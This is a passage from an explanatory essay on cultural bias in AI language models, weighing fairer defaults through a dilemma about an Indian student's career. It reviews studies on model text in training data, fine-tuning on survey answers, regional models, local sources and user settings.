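Developers can remove some machine text before training. Thompson and colleagues suggest using software that detects machine translation and treating a sentence that exists in many languages as a warning sign. This could also remove good translations, such as public health advice, from languages that have little other text. Wikipedia editors have started to limit machine text where it is published. After finding errors in AI translations of articles, they restricted the contributors who were paid to produce them, according to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*.

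In the illustration, removing half of the model text would lower the final share from 66% to about 63% if human writing did not change. If human writing drifted as in the table, removing all of the model text would only slow the rise from about 2 points a round to 1.5, because the human text would carry the framing too. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes how this can happen. A writer asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time, then writes an article about them unaided. No detector would flag the article, even though the model chose the films.

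New human text therefore helps most when its writers draw on something other than a chatbot. Court reports, interviews with elders and local radio phone-ins record events and opinions that didn't come from a model, although the speakers may have picked up some of its words. Developers could also license the archives of local newspapers and publishers. Text from before 2022 is almost free of chatbot influence, though it gradually goes out of date. If such sources replaced a seventh of the human text in the illustration, and only 20% of them used the personal-choice framing, the share using that framing would settle at about 61% without drift. That is a bigger improvement than removing half of the model text would bring.

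Models can also consult local sources when they answer, without new training. Wright and colleagues found that giving models search results made their claims more varied, but the benefit was greater for topics from countries that the search covered well, including the United States. They ran their searches from the United States, which may have kept good local pages out of the results. A developer who wants better answers about Ethiopia would need to search Ethiopian sources that contain more than text translated from English.

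## What a fairer default would be and how to build one

Every score for cultural bias measures a model against a target, and studies often adopt a target without defending it. A dilemma in Jeripity Venkata's audit of chatbot advice shows how much the choice of target matters. A second-year student is failing a degree that the parents chose and borrowed money to pay for. The student wants to leave and pursue a passion, but the parents say this would devastate them and humiliate the family. Suppose the student is a woman in India.

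### Six possible targets

The simplest target gives every culture an equal share of a model's answers, as the DiSCo breakfast test did. With about 195 countries, India would get 0.5%. If shares followed population instead, India would get about 18%. A model whose answers fit India 10% of the time overrepresents it by the first standard and underrepresents it by the second. Either target can make sense for a large batch of outputs, such as a thousand pictures of "a family", but neither helps the student, who gets one reply. A model could match the world's population and still give her advice meant for someone in China 17% of the time.

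Her country's average is a more obvious standard, but nobody has measured the relevant average. The audit seems to have compared advice on this dilemma with people's confidence in the government. The World Values Survey includes a question about whether making one's parents proud has been a main goal in life, but a high average wouldn't settle whether a failing student should stay.

A national average can also hide a lot of disagreement. *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) surveyed five people in each of five Indian regions about everyday customs, such as gifts for new parents. All five regions agreed on only 39% of the 132 questions that had a clear answer in every region. The exact figure is uncertain, because the researchers counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as a disagreement and five people can't represent South India. But when eight models chose among the regions'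 answers without being told which region each came from, they picked those from North and Central India 30–40% more often than expected. A default meant for all of India could therefore give a student in Chennai North Indian answers.

The model could instead try to infer what this particular student is like. Models can often guess a country from a single hint, but a country reveals little about one person's opinions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites a finding that traits such as gender, age and education explain less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements on most subjective tasks. Her own account is better evidence, since she says she has worked seriously on her passion for years and hates the degree.

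Another option is to ask her something first. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, consider this the best way to fill in missing context, for example when someone asks whether a contract is enforceable without saying where. It would be useful to ask the student whether she could pay her own fees, whether her parents would cut her off, and how much their approval matters to her. None of these questions is about culture, and a good adviser would ask a student in Ohio the same things. The drawback is an extra message, which would soon become annoying if a chatbot did it every time.

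Finally, the model could offer several answers. She might leave now, take a term off, transfer to another course, or finish the degree while building up her other work. Someone still has to choose the options and their order, and a list that starts with "follow your passion" keeps much of the old default. A long list can also leave her question unanswered.

No single target suits every request. A tax answer should apply to the right country, and a batch of pictures should be varied. For the student, asking one or two questions and then offering a few realistic options seems better than giving any averaged answer, because the right answer depends mostly on facts about her and her family.

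### The case against a Western default

The case against a Western default would apply equally to a Chinese one, because it doesn't depend on Western values being worse than others. Any answer to the student's question about what to do has to assume how much her parents' wishes should count, and a company abroad has set that weight without asking her. One of the audit's two judges, the model DeepSeek-V3, rated the chatbots' advice across all countries at about 4.5 out of 5 for personal autonomy and 2.8 for family orientation. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) similarly reports that models put more weight on exploration and growth in career questions. People on Reddit's career forums have the same priorities, so some of this emphasis may come from the subject rather than from any one country.

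A default also makes some people do extra work to get a suitable answer. If the student writes in English and names no country, she gets the same reply as an American. Such replies averaged 4.23 out of 5 for individualism. When "I am from India" was added, the average was 3.05, though part of the drop may come from the judges knowing the country.

Arif and colleagues found a similar burden with everyday customs. When prompts named no country, the models' advice matched local custom 22 to 26 percentage points more often for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States than for the other 70 countries. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points. Users in countries such as India therefore have to say where they live to get much of the locally appropriate advice that Australians get by default.

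The last complaint is that defaults erode local expression. In *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026), writers tried out a story-writing app from Google DeepMind. One wanted a sassy character like the older Central Asian women the writer knew, but the model kept making her bland. The same writer asked for a Muslim character and got a generic Muslim name with nothing else changed. If enough writers give up on such details, readers will see fewer of them. That is still a prediction, since the evidence comes from short sessions, and the extra work that defaults create is better documented.

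### The reply

The student already disagrees with the people around her. If a chatbot adopts the average local view, it may side with her parents, when she may have turned to it because everyone she knows already sided with them. Any dissenter, such as an atheist in a religious town, could have the same problem. Guessing a user's culture from their name is even worse, because a student called Fatima Khan could be devout, secular or a third-generation Londoner.

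Some commitments to individual freedom also have a claim to be universal. *UDHRBench* (2026) tests models against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and notes that the EU's AI Act and agreements from UNESCO and the Council of Europe already treat human rights law as a benchmark for AI. Article 23 of the Declaration gives everyone the right to free choice of employment. The Declaration is hard to dismiss as simply Western, since India voted for it in 1948 and an Indian delegate, Hansa Mehta, got "all men" changed to "all human beings" in Article 1.

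There is weak evidence that less Western models give answers that violate human rights more often. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, had five older models answer the World Values Survey and used three models to judge whether the answers violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The violation rate was 15.6% for BLOOM, whose answers were the least Western, and 11.9% for GPT-4. But GPT-3.5, the most Western overall, scored 13.9%, almost the same as the Chinese model Qwen at 14.0%. GPT-3.5 also did worst of the five when measured against Southeast Asia's own human rights declaration. The judges were GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, so they assessed their own answers.

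Critics of the default can accept Article 23, because the right to choose a career protects the student whether she decides to leave or to stay for her parents' sake. Telling her that she must obey would conflict with that right, but the right doesn't justify telling her to follow her passion. Even if she goes against her parents' wishes, she needs local knowledge. She has to talk to parents who are in debt because of her, and it would help to know whether she can transfer without losing the fees and which relative might mediate. A model with an American default may support the choice she wants to make without giving her a workable way to carry it out.

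Defenders of universal standards can answer that respect for custom needs a limit. If parents threatened to lock their daughter in the house, a chatbot should call that abuse. Kazeev and Phan want a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, lawfulness and competence, with cultural adaptation only above it. They note that fewer than half of survey respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say taking a bribe is never justifiable, so a model that followed local opinion might help people pay bribes. They grant that their floor comes from a particular tradition, but argue each part of it can be checked against something other than popularity.

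Yet they don't defend an individualist default. They count individualism and collectivism among the legitimate differences above the floor, and call career guidance that assumes individualism for collectivist users "incompetent, not principled". Their floor doesn't include individual freedom either, so it would need something like the Declaration to protect the student from forced obedience. They also concede that people could judge educational advice by earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, which is much of what she and her parents disagree about. They think the choice should depend on the user's own goal. That seems right, and is another reason to ask her.

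### What users say they want

Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) reports a survey of 81 people from more than 22 countries. Cohere sells language models, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It recruited volunteers through social media and research communities, and half worked in technology or engineering, so they are not representative of users in general.

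About 60 of the 67 people whose main language wasn't English said they switched languages when using AI, mostly to English and mainly for better answers. 38% rated AI's understanding of their culture below 5 out of 10, and 63% said it had violated their cultural norms at least once. Cohere also reports that 67% expressed "moderate to strong agreement" that AI would marginalise their culture or reduce it to stereotypes. That figure includes everyone who chose 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, which many people would read as neutral.

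People most wanted better cultural awareness for creative writing, translation and writing messages. They also wanted it for finding local information and dealing with the law or the government. One person couldn't get an answer when asking in a Croatian dialect whether tram 11 had problems, though questions about a Toronto line worked even when they used the line's nicknames. Another wanted help with job applications and with messages that mix English with Hindi or Punjabi.

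Most of these are requests for competence, which both sides of the moral argument would support. Cohere goes further and concludes that AI should give guidance that reflects the user's cultural background. But it doesn't report asking people whether they want advice that fits their country's values or their own, which is what matters for the student.

### Targeted fine-tuning

Training a finished model further on survey answers is cheap. In September 2026, Czolgowski and Iyasele reported having three open models say how important God is in life, from 1 to 10, while playing 63 kinds of people, such as a Chinese man over 65 with little education. They compared the models' answers with those of real people in each group:

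distance = (1/9) × Σ |F_people(k) − F_model(k)|, for k = 1 to 9

F(k) is the share of answers at k or below. A distance of 0 means identical answers, and 1 means everyone in the group answers at one end of the scale and the model always answers at the other. The distance shows when a model ignores disagreement within a group, which a comparison of averages can miss. If half of a group answers 1 and half answers 10, a model that always answers 5 is close to the average but has a distance of 0.5.

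The researchers then picked the five groups that Bielik, a Polish model, had imitated worst and trained it on 1,180 of those groups' answers to questions unrelated to religion. The training took under 14 minutes on one graphics processor and reduced the distance for those groups by 16.8% on average. In Qwen, a smaller Chinese model, the same method increased the distance by 13.9% for the groups it was meant to help.

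The correction that made Bielik better at imitating Americans also increased its distance from Chinese groups by about 50%. The five groups it imitated worst had all been American, and afterwards they were all older Chinese people. Averaged over all 63 groups, the published changes show a slight increase in distance, of 0.013. Making a Polish model better at imitating Americans is hardly a remedy for a Western default. Every prompt also stated the person's country, so the result doesn't show how the model behaves when no country is given.

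Arif and colleagues trained three models on customs from 67 countries and tested them on eight others. They also tried adding training examples in which the model corrected a prompt's false claim about a custom. The table shows how often the models' free-form advice matched the documented custom in the eight new countries.

| Model | Extra training | Country named | True custom also stated | False custom also stated |
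|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 60% | 92% | 17% |
| | Customs | 67% | 100% | 6% |
| | Customs and corrections | 68% | 86% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 12B | None | 63% | 94% | 16% |
| | Customs | 71% | 100% | 4% |
| | Customs and corrections | 70% | 87% | 88% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | None | 74% | 95% | 47% |
| | Customs | 77% | 100% | 18% |
| | Customs and corrections | 74% | 89% | 93% |

Training on customs alone brought gains of 4 to 8 points but made the models more likely to accept false statements. The corrections fixed this, but the models then followed true statements less often and were less likely to go along with a genuine request from a person in the scenario. Such a model might tell the student that she is wrong about her own family. These tests also named the country, so they don't show whether the default changed.

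### Regional models

Several countries now have their own models, but a locally built model doesn't necessarily reflect local values. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) compared six models made for India with six global ones. The Indian models matched Indian values and customs no better than the global ones. An average American's answers were closer to Indian values than any Indian model's were. Prompts designed to bring out Indian culture barely helped, and some Indian models did worse than the global models they were built on.

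The same study had 115 Indians write essays and an email using suggestions from either an Indian or a global model. Both models made the writing more Western or more exotic. Of the tests of remedies, this one comes closest to measuring default behaviour, because people were simply writing about their favourite food or festival.

Most of the Indian models were small, and some were global models with extra training in Indian languages. *Fluent but Foreign* attributes the results to a shortage of local text, especially in pretraining, so a model trained on Indian sources from the start might do better. The advantage of Chinese models on local questions in Chinese suggests that a regional model can also be worth having for its knowledge.

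A national model may reflect its government's preferred narrative instead of a foreign company's. A ministry that pays for the model could influence which newspapers and textbooks it is trained on, and the model might then present one region, religion or account of history as the national culture. According to Kazeev and Phan, some governments already require models to endorse particular claims, and some developers comply while others leave the market. They distinguish this from laws that only require silence, since a model can decline to discuss a subject without saying anything false. Foreign companies face the same laws, so their models carry this risk too. The risk is greater where a subsidised national model has no real competitors, and users there would need some way to check its answers on disputed subjects.

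### Locally sourced data

The most common recommendation is to train models on more local text. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) calls for investment in text for underrepresented languages and in local AI development. But the text's content may matter more than its language. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an experiment by Jinnai in which a model trained on English text with Japanese moral norms did better than one trained on Japanese text with Western norms. So translating American advice columns into Hindi would probably do little for the student.

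Developers can also give a model local information when it answers. In Arif and colleagues' main test, stating the true custom along with the country raised the share of suitable advice to between 93% and 96%. This result is partly circular, because the judges scored the advice against the same custom. When the stated custom was false, the share fell to between 16% and 43%. When the prompt attributed the false custom to a guide to local customs, in a test on a smaller sample, the share fell to between 5% and 8%. A system that looks up local customs therefore needs accurate sources to give suitable advice.

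Information about a place may be written by outsiders. The customs in this test came from the Cultural Atlas, a reference site hosted by the Australian broadcaster SBS, and a Chinese model turned them into scenarios. Local writers could give a fuller picture, including local disagreements, but their work would cost more, and someone would have to decide which writers to include. None of these experiments tested whether adding such material to the training data changes a model's answers when the user doesn't name a country.

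### User-controlled settings

OpinionGPT, another project that Czolgowski and Iyasele describe, lets users choose a geographic, political, gender or age perspective through eleven small add-ons to one model. This makes the bias visible, but a single setting for a whole region's opinions risks the same stereotypes as guessing from a name.

Giving users control over details may be more useful. After writers complained that a small change could rewrite the whole plot, Mirowski and colleagues let them lock individual parts of a story. Writers in follow-up sessions liked the added flexibility, but the researchers don't report whether characters were less likely to be white and middle-class by default. More controls can also put people off, and one writer without a technical background had found the app "very stressful".

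Settings change only how a model behaves when prompted, so anyone who never opens the menu still gets the old default. But a saved setting lets people explain where they live only once. Developers could ask for a location when someone signs up and use it for laws, prices and trams, but not to assume what that person values. The student's chatbot would then base its answers on how Indian universities handle transfers and fees, but it would still have to ask her how much her parents' wishes should count.
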